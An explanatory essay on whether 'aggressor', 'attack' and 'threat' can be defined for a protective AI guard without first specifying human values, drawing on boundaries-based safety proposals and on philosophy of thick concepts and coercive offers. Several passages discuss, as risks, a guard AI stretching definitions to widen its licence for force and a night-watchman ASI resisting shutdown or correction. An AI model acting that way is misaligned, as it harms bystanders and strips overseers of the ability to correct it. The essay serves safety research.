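# Whether "Threat" and "Aggressor" Can Be Defined Without Defining Human Values

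## The question and the terms it turns on

Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about in a form that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system could follow. Researchers call this the problem of specifying human values, and much research on the safety of advanced AI runs into it. Some researchers propose to avoid it by giving the system a short list of things it must never do to anyone, and letting it use force only against aggressors. This plan works only if a designer can define "aggressor", "attack" and "threat", or a machine can learn them, before anyone has specified human values.

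Chris Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, explained the appeal of a minimal morality for AI ("MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", the smallest version of a thing that works). Ideally, he wrote, the first AI system with general abilities would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Since that seemed very hard, it might be easier to remove the danger of extinction first, with a system that understands only as much of ethics as safety requires. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad" and whose safety plan had British government funding, hoped to build that minimum out of boundaries. A boundary separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings, as a cell's membrane or a person's skin does, and can be modeled mathematically. In a comment that Lakin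 reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Dalrymple called defending the boundaries of sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

### Why designers add a defense exception

A system whose only rule is never to cross a person's boundary will hurt no one, but it can stop almost no one from hurting others. If one person attacks another with a knife, the rule forbids the system from seizing the attacker's arm, because that would cross the attacker's boundary.

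Some designers accept this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives them a few "hard constraints", including a ban on serious help to anyone seeking weapons of mass casualty. These constraints restrict only what Claude itself does and do not direct it to prevent attacks by others. Anthropic admits that this has unattractive results, which it accepts for the sake of predictability. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's much more dangerous attack. This approach seems reasonable for an assistant that is not the only safeguard, but it makes little sense for a system whose whole job is protection. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) asked for what is missing, a way of using boundaries that helps protect people against anyone who violates those boundaries.

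There are two obvious ways to supply it. One is to make the system reduce boundary violations overall, whoever commits them. Lakin considered this when a commenter on his compilation pointed out that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated a boundary and that most people would have approved. He disliked how close it came to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total result. His worry is justified, because a system that minimizes total violations may injure an innocent person whenever doing so prevents two other injuries. The other way is a defense exception, which lets a system do things to an aggressor that it may not do to anyone else. This protects innocent people only by singling out the aggressor, so it depends on how "aggressor" is defined.

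In August 2022, in remarks that Lakin collected in his 2023 post on minimal morality, Dalrymple described a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees everyone a basic level of security and does nothing more. It would minimize the worst boundary violation that any citizen suffers, along with any shortfall in basic resources. By February 2023 he was writing that a watchman able to threaten force credibly was necessary, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". Defending aggressors' boundaries limits what the watchman may do to them, but it must still determine which of two people struggling over a knife to hold back.

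Eric Neyman independently arrived at nearly the same proposal. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any human, with the narrow job of keeping the peace between states. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia invaded anyway, it would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring people. One commenter replied that rules against "initiating violence" are hard to make rigorous. Is trespassing or squatting violence? What if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people? Neyman had already conceded part of this. He wrote that to get China to agree, the founding powers might have to include an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, which he would regret. In that case, the great powers would settle the meaning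 of "aggression" by bargaining.

*Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, January 2024) asks how one could protect a boundary, starting with the example of a cat that someone stabs with a sword. Three conditions had to hold: there was a potential threat, the threat and the cat collided, and the cat failed to defend itself. One can therefore reduce threats, prevent collisions, or make the victim harder to hurt. When a commenter asked what a "threat" is "in full generality" and what makes a collision dangerous, Lakin answered that he was not immediately sure how to define these. His post gave only an example of a threat, "a sword, or a person with a sword", in which only the person can be an aggressor.

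The same commenter worried that people would use defensive power to strike inside other people's boundaries, as they have done with nearly every weapon. Lakin shared the worry but pointed to encryption, which lets people defend themselves without giving them any power to attack. He was unsure whether any physical defense is like that. The commenter doubted it, saying that the easiest physical defense to certify is a thick shell, which a strong enough blow strips away. Encryption can protect someone without defining an aggressor because it keeps out everyone who lacks the key, whatever they intend, whereas anyone who uses force has to choose a target.

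### Ada and her guard

Suppose an AI guard protects a shopkeeper named Ada. It may use force against a person who is attacking her, but may not otherwise harm anyone. Four people then come into her life.

Ben cuts Ada with a blade. He may be a robber or her surgeon. Cora opens a rival shop across the street and takes most of Ada's customers. Dev publishes criticism of Ada's business, and she loses a contract because of it. Eli does nothing to Ada, but he stands where the guard wants to act, say in the doorway between the guard and Ben.

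The surgeon example comes from Dalrymple, in his dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). A patient may consent to being cut to have a tumor removed, and a guard that only protects skin from being cut would stop the operation. Most people immediately see the robber as the only aggressor in these cases, but it is less clear how they decide. They cannot be judging by the size of the injury, since a surgeon may cut deeper than a robber, or by the size of the loss, since Cora may cost Ada far more than the robber takes from the till.

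### Two senses of "threat"

Dictionaries separate two uses of "threat". Merriam-Webster defines it as an expression of intention to inflict injury or damage, and as "one that threatens". It also lists a third sense, a sign of something impending, such as rain. Dictionary.com adds to the first sense that the speaker may make the harm conditional on some action.

A danger is a source of possible harm, like a falling rock, an armed man, or Lakin's sword. A danger can exist without anyone intending anything. To recognize one, the guard must predict what will happen and know what counts as harm to Ada. A coercive proposal has the form "do this or I will make you worse off". It needs a speaker, a hearer, and a baseline, which is the state of affairs we compare with the outcome to decide whether the hearer is worse off.

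A robber who says "your money or your life" is both dangerous and making a coercive proposal, which may be why the two senses of "threat" are easy to confuse. But a coercive proposal need not put anyone's body or territory at risk. Neyman wanted his watchman to prevent extortion in negotiations between states, such as the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A second commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because each side uses its leverage to change what the other does.

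Deterrence is itself a coercive proposal. When Neyman's watchman tells Russia to stop or lose its weapons, it is saying "do this or I will make you worse off". A rule that counted everyone who makes such proposals as an aggressor would count the watchman. The rule's designer must therefore explain how the watchman's warning differs from the robber's without relying on their wording.

### What "without values" can mean

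People who hope to define "aggressor" without first specifying human values may be hoping for any of three things.

They may want a definition in non-evaluative words, one that refers to movements, causes and probabilities but never uses "wrong", "harm" or "right". Andrew Critch, whose mathematical work on boundaries Dalrymple relied on, hoped to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and Lakin listed being "distinct from preferences" among their attractions. The definition must also agree, at least roughly, with what people mean by the word, since otherwise any non-evaluative definition would do. That agreement is hard to get even for a cell. A commenter on Lakin's post about formalizing safety noted that viruses generally do not break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in as it does nutrients. The commenter could not say what separates infection from feeding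 without mentioning preferences. Words such as "aggressor" may also describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" does, and philosophers call such concepts thick.

A second hope is that a machine could learn the concept even if nobody can write the definition, much as children learn to recognize faces. Whether this avoids relying on human values depends on the training examples. If they record only what happened (who moved, who bled, who ran), without labeling any event wrongful, and the learner still separates robberies from surgeries, then it has learned the distinction without value labels. Some researchers expect this of certain concepts, which they call natural abstractions. These are summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Systems that learn from human writing are harder to classify. People constantly write about who started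 a fight and who deserved what, so the values are in the text before anyone adds a label.

The most demanding hope is for a concept whose meaning stays the same even when a system would gain by broadening it. The guard has a reason to broaden "aggressor", because the label permits actions it otherwise could not take. If its designers score it on Ada's income, its score is higher when Cora counts as an aggressor. Human users have a similar motive. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that offensive and defensive weapons are difficult to distinguish cleanly because so much depends on use, yet defensive force is easier to justify and tends to be given more latitude.

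A definition could match human judgment on every case anyone has checked and still fail, because the system can look for unchecked cases. Thomas Cederborg (2024) made this point in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, using the example of a man named Steve who shares his surroundings with a clever AI. Plugging every hole that humans can find in the definition of Steve's boundary is not enough, since the AI may find others. Cederborg concluded that safety requires preventing situations in which such an AI wants to hurt Steve at all. His argument concerns a hostile AI. A guard that merely benefits from a loose definition has a weaker motive, but it can search for holes in the same way.

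*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons systems with built-in limits on offensive use. It warns that the logic which decides when they fire must withstand deception by the operator as well as by adversaries, since an operator who can feed the shield false evidence of an attack can use it to attack. Neyman's watchman would stop attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed in advance. If its definition of aggression was wrong, it would also stop people who noticed the error and tried to correct it by any other route.

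### How much value information a definition uses

There is a wide range between a definition with no values in it and a complete account of ethics. A definition's value input is the amount of evaluative information it needs, and it has four levels. The crude definitions in the table show how each level affects the people around Ada.

| Value input | A crude definition of "aggressor" | Result |
|---|---|---|
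| None | Whoever pushes an object through Ada's skin | Catches the robber and the surgeon alike; leaves Cora, Dev and Eli alone |
| Ada's interests | Whoever leaves Ada worse off | Catches the robber and clears a surgeon who cures her; also catches Cora and Dev, and perhaps Eli if he delays the guard |
| Entitlements | Whoever infringes one of Ada's rights | Catches the robber; clears a surgeon with her consent; clears Cora, Dev and Eli if the rules protect competition, criticism and standing in doorways |
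| A full weighing of values | Whoever the guard ought, all things considered, to stop | Gives the right answer in every case, provided that the guard already has the whole of ethics |

The second level is less simple than it looks. The guard needs to know only about Ada, but her interests and her wishes can diverge. A surgeon who operates against her refusal and saves her life leaves her better off, but many people would still say that he attacked her. A definition based on interests would also count too many people as aggressors, because nearly everyone who competes with Ada, or tells the truth about her, makes her worse off in some respect.

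Entitlements, the rules on who has a right to what, give the verdicts that most people want here, but someone has to supply the rules. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple observed that boundaries around property and communities depend on culture, custom and local law, and so vary widely. The commenter thought this was partly an advantage, since a designer could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects. The commenter also suggested that preserving life might need no such choices, but then listed cases that put this in doubt: when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol one person may feed another.

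A full moral weighing handles even conflicts between entitlements, such as the one between Hitler's right not to be killed and the rights of the people he was killing. But a designer who could specify that weighing would already have solved the problem of defining human values and would not need a shortcut.

Even a definition at the lowest level contains one value judgment, because somebody chose to protect Ada. Lakin proposed to specify boundaries for the beings that "humanity values", and he noted in the discussion that there are many possible boundaries that nobody values. The word "security" raises the same problem in political science, where Baldwin (1997) observed in *The concept of security* that proposals to redefine it usually rest in part on normative arguments about which values of which people deserve protection. Choosing whom to protect is a far smaller task than specifying everything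 that people care about, so the hope can be partly right. A definition may need Ada's name and a list of her rights but no view on what makes a life go well. The answer can also differ from word to word, since a guard may need less value input to recognize a danger than to recognize an aggressor.

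## Whether "aggressor" splits into a factual and an evaluative part

Someone who calls Ben an aggressor reports something he did and usually condemns it. If a designer could separate the two, the guard would only have to learn which movements, causes and intentions make someone an aggressor, and people could do the condemning themselves. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the description and the evaluation in words like this can be separated.

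The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as cruel and courageous. He contrasted them with thin ones, such as good, wrong and ought, which evaluate while describing very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams held that a thick concept is "guided by the world", because whether it applies depends on what happened, and also "action-guiding", because it often gives someone a reason to act. For example, an act can be bad without being selfish, since a selfish act must put the agent's interests ahead of other people's to some degree.

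"Aggressor" looks like a good candidate for this split. Cora could cheat her suppliers without being an aggressor, so the facts limit when the word applies. The word also guides action unusually directly, because the defense exception lets the guard use force once it applies.

### "Rude" and "lewd"

In 1958 the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that an evaluation can follow from plain facts. Calling a remark rude condemns it, but anyone who accepts that the remark caused offense by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it was rude. If Foot was right, a designer could write down the facts that make someone an aggressor, and the condemnation would follow from the meaning of the word, with no separate theory of value.

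R. M. Hare, Foot's main opponent, replied that the same reasoning would force people to accept the contempt in ethnic slurs. Later writers made his point with the word "lewd". If "this is an overt sexual display" entails "this is lewd", and "lewd" entails "bad in a certain way", then anyone who notices an overt sexual display must disapprove of it. But people notice such displays without disapproving and without contradicting themselves.

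Foot had a partial answer. Someone who hates the word "prune" and always says "dried plum" is still eating prunes, so the display can be lewd even if someone refuses to call it that. This may justify the inference from the facts to the word, but a person can still call the display lewd in a flat tone and think no worse of the dancer.

The same gap exists for "aggressor". If a designer defines an aggressor as whoever first uses force on another person, then a woman who tackles a stranger just before he pushes a child onto a railway line is an aggressor, and calling her one does not imply that she did anything wrong. The designer is free to define the word that way. But permitting force against everyone who fits the definition is a judgment about how the guard may treat her, and the definition does not justify that judgment.

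### The outsider who cannot predict

A designer might therefore look for a better description, one that fits exactly the people whom competent speakers call aggressors, and leave the disapproval aside. Many philosophers think that an argument drawn from a 1981 paper by John McDowell rules this out. It has become known as the disentangling argument, or more accurately the anti-disentangling argument. Applied to "aggressor", it runs as follows:

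1. Suppose that the concept consists of a factual description plus disapproval, and that the description fits all aggressors and nobody else.
2. Then someone could learn the description without understanding what speakers disapprove of, and still apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. Nobody could do that.
4. So there is no such description.

The argument depends on step 3. McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who makes no attempt to understand what its members admire. He doubted that the outsider could always predict which new acts they would praise. Suppose a similar outsider has seen people call the robber an aggressor but not the surgeon, and must then classify three new cases: Ada's brother yanks her by the hair out of the path of a van, a bailiff with a court order forces her door, and a customer kisses her on the cheek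 although she has stepped back. A perfect record of who moved where in the first two cases does not obviously settle the next three. Knowing what people mind about being grabbed would help the outsider a great deal.

Williams allowed that an "insightful observer", such as an anthropologist, can learn to anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, by grasping the concept's evaluative point in imagination. The argument concerns an outsider who does not grasp that point even in imagination.

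Hare rejected step 3. He wrote that a hard-bitten person who sees nothing admirable in kindness can still predict whom others will call kind, even when the new example differs a little from the old ones. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replied that Hare had assumed the point in dispute, that kind people share some factual quality from which to extrapolate. But Blomberg also found the disentangling argument weaker than its frequent use suggests. It rests on an intuition about a thought experiment, and its supporters had not explained how grasping a community's values in imagination differs from accepting them.

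He put the burden of proof on Hare, who had to show that every thick concept has a factual equivalent, while McDowell's side needed only one exception. But because one exception is enough, a victory for McDowell's side would not settle the case of "aggressor". An outsider who cannot work out how to apply "lewd" might still be able to apply "aggressor".

Step 3 faces a further difficulty. A designer needs a description that picks out the right people, whether or not it is what "aggressor" means. Someone might discover a factual description that fits all aggressors, just as chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned by studying the meaning of "water". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out that the argument counts against any view on which a thick concept and a factual one cover the same cases, including views on which the factual one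 is no part of the meaning. To count against all these views, step 3 must rule out the possibility that an outsider could ever discover such a description. That is much harder to believe than the claim that an outsider could not pick up the word by listening.

### Shapelessness and the reply from patterns

McDowell suggested why the outsider would fail. Most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some fact. McDowell noted that, even so, the acts an evaluative word applies to may not form a group that anyone could recognize from the facts alone. A list of those acts might grow forever without any factual feature that unites them.

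*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) defines a concept's shape as what all its instances have in common. An evaluative concept is shapeless if its instances share only something evaluative. On this view, the instances have no factual feature in common, which is a stronger claim than that English has no word for one. The philosopher Margaret Little illustrated shapelessness with cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap is painful but not cruel. It is hard to explain why without using the idea of cruelty.

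The outsider's failure does not imply shapelessness, though shapelessness would explain it. A factual pattern might exist but be too intricate for anyone to spot without sharing, or at least understanding, the insiders' evaluations. Roberts observed that the outsider would then be very unlikely to succeed, but still could. She said explicitly that McDowell's remarks do not establish shapelessness, and added that nobody has a knockdown argument against it either.

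The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen gave another reason for caution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* (2025). He counts "painful" as a non-evaluative word, yet it may be impossible to say what all instances of pain, across all sentient creatures, have in common without using the concept of pain. A word can therefore resist paraphrase for reasons that have nothing to do with values.

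Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argued that people could not learn a word from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases unless the examples shared a pattern they could pick up. Their illustration shows how much our verdicts depend on facts. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we hear that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result.

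New facts can reverse the verdict on Ben in the same way. He cut Ada, which looks like an attack. Then it turns out that she asked him to, and then that he had lied to her about being a surgeon. A believer in shapelessness can accept this, because the dispute is about whether the list of such facts ever ends, or follows any rule that one could state without evaluating. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defense of shapelessness against the charge by Jackson and his colleagues that it violates a platitude about predicates.

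Jonathan Dancy, another defender, replied that a learner might master a shapeless concept. According to Blomberg, Dancy pointed to connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn from examples without explicit rules. Simon Blackburn agreed with McDowell that some concepts lack a factual shape, but expected most to have one because concepts with a shape are easier to teach and learn. He gave "funny", "gross" and "divine" as examples of shapeless concepts, but thought "cruel" and "courageous" had a shape.

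Dancy's reply is ambiguous for anyone building a guard. A trained network is a fixed calculation that turns facts about a case into a verdict. If it sorted every possible case as people do, the calculation would itself be a factual description of the concept, though far too long to write down or understand. Roberts would deny that such a description amounts to a shape unless the cases really resembled one another. If the cases don't resemble one another, a network's success on past cases is a poor reason to expect it to get the next one right, especially if the guard has something to gain from a mistake.

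### Two ways to keep the parts separate

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accepted that an outsider could not master a thick concept, but denied that this makes its factual and evaluative parts inseparable. In their analysis of "distributively just", as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, they proposed that to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has some unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. The word specifies what kind of properties these are, but we can only determine which properties of that kind count by making an evaluation.

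In their analysis of courage, the description itself contains a second evaluation. A courageous person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh it, so one must already know which goals are good to tell which acts fit the description. Roberts agreed that the anti-disentangling argument fails against analyses like these. It succeeds only where the factual part is supposed to cover exactly the same cases as the whole concept.

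One could analyze "aggressor" in the same way, as someone who acts wrongly because of some unspecified property of the force they use, or are about to use, against another person. The factual part alone would work much like the rule about piercing Ada's skin. It would not count Cora and Dev as aggressors, since they use no force, but it would not distinguish the robber from the surgeon.

How much this helps depends on how narrow the factual part is. A "force" condition misses a man who kills Ada by hiding her insulin and a thief who empties her bank account from another country. If a designer replaces "force" with "serious harm" to include them, Cora meets the condition again. Roberts noted that someone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible need not accept even a rough factual condition on when they apply. A tactful act might show no concern for anyone's feelings, and an aggressor might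 likewise use no force.

Väyrynen held instead that the condemnation usually comes from how speakers use a thick word, not from its meaning. Because everyone knows that people who say "lewd" mostly disapprove of lewdness, a speaker who uses the word conveys disapproval without asserting it.

Some evidence on whether a word's evaluation is part of its meaning comes from sentences in which a speaker tries to cancel the evaluation. Denying it outright sounds wrong, as when someone calls taking the last piece of cake selfish and adds that they do not mean it was bad in any way. Cancelling it indirectly often works better. In an example from Matti Eklund, someone enjoys a carnival but complains that it was not lewd enough and hopes for better next year. Her complaint would be hard to make sense of if disapproval were part of the meaning of "lewd".

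The evaluation also survives in sentences that do not apply the word to anyone. People who see nothing good in sexual restraint tend to avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they are equally reluctant to say that she is not chaste or to ask whether she is. Defenders of evaluative meaning have replies to both kinds of evidence, for instance that the carnival-goer is not using "lewd" literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia concedes that the intuitions involved may be less firm and less widely shared than either side would like.

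If Väyrynen is right, sorting acts by whether they are cruel is not in itself evaluative. This may still not give the guard what it needs, because his view concerns the overall verdict on the things a word applies to. It allows the word's meaning to contain a narrower evaluation, such as the judgment about good goals in Elstein and Hurka's account of courage. So "aggressor" might contain no condemnation and still require a judgment about who had a right to do what.

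### Testing "threat", "attack" and "aggressor"

The same kinds of sentence can show where evaluation enters the meaning of each of the three words a designer might base a defense exception on. These results rely on intuitions about ordinary English, so surveys of speakers could overturn them.

Calling a loose rock above a path a threat to the walkers below does not condemn the rock. It makes no sense to call the rock justified, since a rock does nothing for reasons. A threat can be justified when the word means a coercive proposal, such as a tenant's warning that she will sue. In the sense of danger, "threat" carries no moral verdict, but it does carry a modest evaluation, because saying that a rock threatens Ada implies that it could make something worse for her.

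A threat must also be a threat to someone or something. Ada's guard is a threat to the robber. Cora is a threat to Ada's shop, and even an investor who is proud of Cora could say so without criticizing her. This makes "threat" the easiest of the three words to learn without any moral views, and the worst one to use for deciding when force is permitted.

"A justified attack" is not a contradiction. Most people think the Allies were right to attack the German army in Normandy in 1944. A football coach can hope that her team attacks more in the second half. The word does not require an agent, since acid attacks metal. "Attack" passes the tests for a word without built-in condemnation at least as easily as "lewd" does.

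"Attack" is harder to define. Consent seems to explain why the surgeon is not attacking Ada, but two boxers attack each other with full consent. An aim to harm seems to explain why the boxers are attacking each other, but not why a well-meaning surgeon who ignores Ada's refusal is attacking her. A single factual feature is therefore hard to find, though the difficulty might come from context rather than values, as Väyrynen suggests for other words. We can also say that Dev attacked Ada's business in print, so a rule against "attacks" must be limited to some kind of act if it is to protect critics.

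"A justified aggressor" sounds much stranger, though not quite contradictory. The Allies attacked in Normandy, but few people would call them the aggressors there, and the natural explanation is that Germany had started the war. But a boxing trainer can complain that his fighter was too passive and hope that she will be the aggressor in the next round. This use resembles Eklund's carnival example, and it suggests that the condemnation comes from the settings in which we normally use the word.

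One can also call a country the aggressor whether or not it was right to act. "Aggressor" then means roughly the side that struck first, and an aggressor can be justified. But to decide who struck first, we have to decide what counts as a first strike. In December 1978, after Khmer Rouge troops had raided Vietnamese villages, Vietnam invaded Cambodia and overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Whether Vietnam was the aggressor depends on whether we count from the raids or from the invasion, and on what response the raids entitled it to make. Calling a country the aggressor in this sense does not condemn it, but still requires a judgment about what it was entitled to do. Theories of self-defense differ on whether someone can be fully justified and still be open to defensive force.

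### A learner that watches but does not share the values

Suppose the guard has no moral concerns of its own but can watch people who do for as long as it likes. If Hare was right, it could learn to predict their use of "aggressor" from the similarities between old and new cases and ignore their disapproval. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would add that there must be a pattern to find, because people found it from finitely many examples. But people have similar bodies, a fear of pain and a long upbringing, and a machine without these might find a different pattern that fits the same examples and diverges from ours only in unfamiliar cases.

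On Elstein and Hurka's account, the guard could identify the general kind of act by itself and use people's verdicts to work out which properties of that kind matter. Before then, it could still rule out people who used no force. On Väyrynen's account, the guard could ignore the condemnation that "aggressor" conveys but not the setting, since a shove that makes someone an aggressor in a quiet shop may not do so on a crowded train.

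If "aggressor" is shapeless, the guard could not learn to identify aggressors from records of movements and injuries alone, however many it collected. It would have to model what people care about when they object to being grabbed, cut or robbed. Designers hoped to avoid specifying this, but it would be only a part of human values, and Williams's example of the anthropologist suggests that the guard could understand it without adopting it.

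However, understanding an evaluative term does not necessarily motivate someone to act on it. An anthropologist who can predict perfectly which dances a village will call lewd has no reason to stop dancing. Similarly, a guard that can predict whom people would call the aggressor may still use force against Cora if its score depends on Ada's income. To prevent this, its designers would have to make the prediction the condition for using force, but the guard would then gain by influencing what people see before they judge.

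## Coercive proposals: worse off compared with what

People can put pressure on Ada without touching her. Ben might tell her to pay him every week or he will break her windows. Cora might offer to buy Ada's shop for half of what it was worth before Cora opened her own across the street. Most people would call Ben's proposal a threat and Cora's an offer, though not a generous one. Yet Ben and Cora both tell Ada that one thing will happen if she agrees and another if she refuses.

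Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, contrasts threats with offers, which are proposals to make someone better off. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. It is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient below the baseline, and an offer if refusing leaves her at the baseline and accepting lifts her above it. If Ada's baseline is an ordinary week with unbroken windows, Ben is threatening her.

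This rule covers only offers worth taking. Stevens (1988) pointed out in *Coercive Offers* that a handful of beans for a cow is still an offer, although the cow's owner does better to refuse. He therefore compared each option with what the same option would have been if nobody had made the proposal. An offer improves one option and a threat worsens one, and each leaves the other option unchanged. "Take my beans for your cow or I will kill you" improves one option and worsens the other, and philosophers call it a throffer. To apply this version, Ada's guard must know how she would have fared if Ben had never asked, both if she paid him and if she didn't.

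The guard must also know how much the difference matters to Ada. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, held that a threat coerces only if complying is better for the victim than refusing by more than some threshold. "Your money or your life" clearly meets it, and "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" clearly doesn't. He was unsure about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer, and thought the concept of coercion was probably no more precise than that. He also left open how to treat a victim with a pathological fear of tied shoelaces. These difficulties require only knowledge of what Ada cares about, but the baseline raises a deeper problem.

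### The slave owner and the drug supplier

Most of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will not beat the slave the next day if the slave performs a certain task.

Suppose an owner who would otherwise beat his slave proposes not to if the slave does a task. The beating is worth −10 to the slave, the task −2, and a day with neither 0. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect from his owner, which is −10, because refusing leaves him no worse off and accepting leaves him 8 better off. It is a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery, because that baseline is 0 and refusing leaves him 10 below it.

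In another of Nozick's cases, a supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20. Today he refuses to sell and says he will give the addict the drug only if the addict beats up a certain person. The same numbers fit if a dose at the usual price is worth 0 to the addict, a day without the drug −10, and a free dose in return for the beating −2. The expected baseline is now 0. If we suppose, as Zimmerman did, that morality requires the supplier to supply no drugs, the moral baseline is −10, so the two baselines are the reverse of those in the earlier case.

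| Proposal | Refusing | Accepting | Expected baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner: do the task or I will beat you as usual | −10 | −2 | −10, so an offer | 0, so a threat |
| Usual supplier: beat him up or you get no drug | −10 | −2 | 0, so a threat | −10, so an offer |
| Stranger: beat him up and I will give you the drug | −10 | −2 | −10, so an offer | −10, so an offer |

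The stranger in the last row approaches the addict after the police have arrested the addict's usual supplier. The stranger had no part in the arrest. He gives the addict exactly the choice that the usual supplier gave him, so a guard that examined only the choice could not tell the two proposals apart. Stevens added that even the usual supplier makes no threat if the addict can easily buy from someone else for $20, because refusing then leaves him no worse off.

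Nozick thought that both the slave and the addicted customer receive threats. He proposed that when the expected and moral baselines diverge, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be a slave, so the moral baseline applies to him, while the customer prefers to get his usual dose, so the expected baseline applies.

Nozick's rule always selects the higher of the two baselines, so a proposal counts as a threat whenever refusing it leaves the recipient below either one. The rule also makes the answer depend on the recipient's wishes, which the philosopher Daniel Lyons criticized in 1975. An addict who longs to quit may prefer the course of events in which nobody sells him drugs. The supplier's proposal then counts as an offer, although the supplier has said and done nothing different.

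Lyons kept both baselines but made coercion depend on what the parties know instead of what the recipient prefers. On his account, as Zimmerman quotes it, an offer is coercive if the proposer knows that the recipient is rationally reluctant to trade on these terms, and the recipient knows either that he has a right to the good on easier terms or that he would have received it on easier terms if the proposer had not seen a chance to trade. Suppose someone has owed Ada money for years and now agrees to repay it only if she does an unpleasant job for him. She has stopped expecting the money, so repayment is better than her expected baseline, but she has a right to it without doing the job.

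Another of Lyons's examples shows why the expected baseline is unreliable on its own. A dictator takes away all his subjects' civil liberties and then returns them one by one in exchange for disagreeable work. Each exchange leaves the subjects better off than they could otherwise expect to be, because the dictator has lowered their expectations. Similarly, if for the last ten years a gang has broken the windows of every shop that would not pay, a shopkeeper who does not pay should expect broken windows.

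### What to subtract

Harry Frankfurt replied to Nozick in 1973 that the normal course of events is the wrong comparison even for everyday trade. According to *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on his argument, a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead compared the proposed intervention with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened. Without the merchant's sale, the customer would keep her money and have no goods, so any sale she accepts is an improvement. Ben's proposed intervention would make Ada worse off, because her windows would stay whole without him.

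The subtraction baseline doesn't depend on rights, and it doesn't change when a proposer builds up a habit. However, it requires a way to tell intervening from not intervening. Stevens gave the example of a parent who tells a child she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. Paying pocket money is the intervention, and without it the child has nothing, so the parent's threat counts as an offer. A magistrate's offer not to fine an offender who pleads guilty counts as a threat, because without the magistrate there would be no fine.

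Frankfurt had foreseen such difficulties, and said that withholding a benefit can amount to a threat when the recipient cannot readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and is asked an unfair or improper price. Under these conditions, the drug supplier's proposal is again a threat, because a beating is an improper price for a dose. But deciding which prices are improper requires a moral judgment. Stevens thought the price condition was also mistaken, because an employer who says "stop embezzling or I will fire you" asks nothing unfair, yet she is threatening her employee.

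It is also unclear how much to remove from the actual situation to get the baseline. If we remove only the slave owner's proposal, the slave still gets his usual beating, but if we remove the owner, there is no beating. Nozick noticed a similar choice with punishment. Life in a world without any punishment for crime might be terrible even for the criminal, so compared with that world, "if you do that, I will punish you" might count as an offer. Nozick therefore removed only the one act of punishing. Zimmerman saw no reason to rule out removing the whole type of act when we can work out what the world would then be like. In a perfectly competitive market, removing one employer's wage offer changes nothing for a worker, because every other employer pays the same, but removing all such offers might change a great deal.

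### The moral baseline and its uses

Alan Wertheimer (*Coercion*, 1987) gave up the search for a single baseline. The handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) lists his three tests. The statistical test compares the proposal with what would predictably happen to the recipient without it. The moral test compares it with what she has a right to. The phenomenological test depends on how the proposal looks or feels to her. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning man only if the man promises him $10,000. By the statistical test this is an offer, since the man would otherwise drown. By the moral test it is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him. The drowning man may well experience it as an offer, because he compares it with his current situation rather than with what he has a right to.

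Wertheimer thought that which test to use should depend on the purpose of the claim about coercion. If so, a guard's designers should use the moral test, because the label is supposed to help justify force. Scott Anderson reads Wertheimer similarly in *Notes to Coercion*, which accompanies his Stanford Encyclopedia entry. On his reading, one needs a moralized baseline to tell when coercion is wrongful or changes the victim's responsibility.

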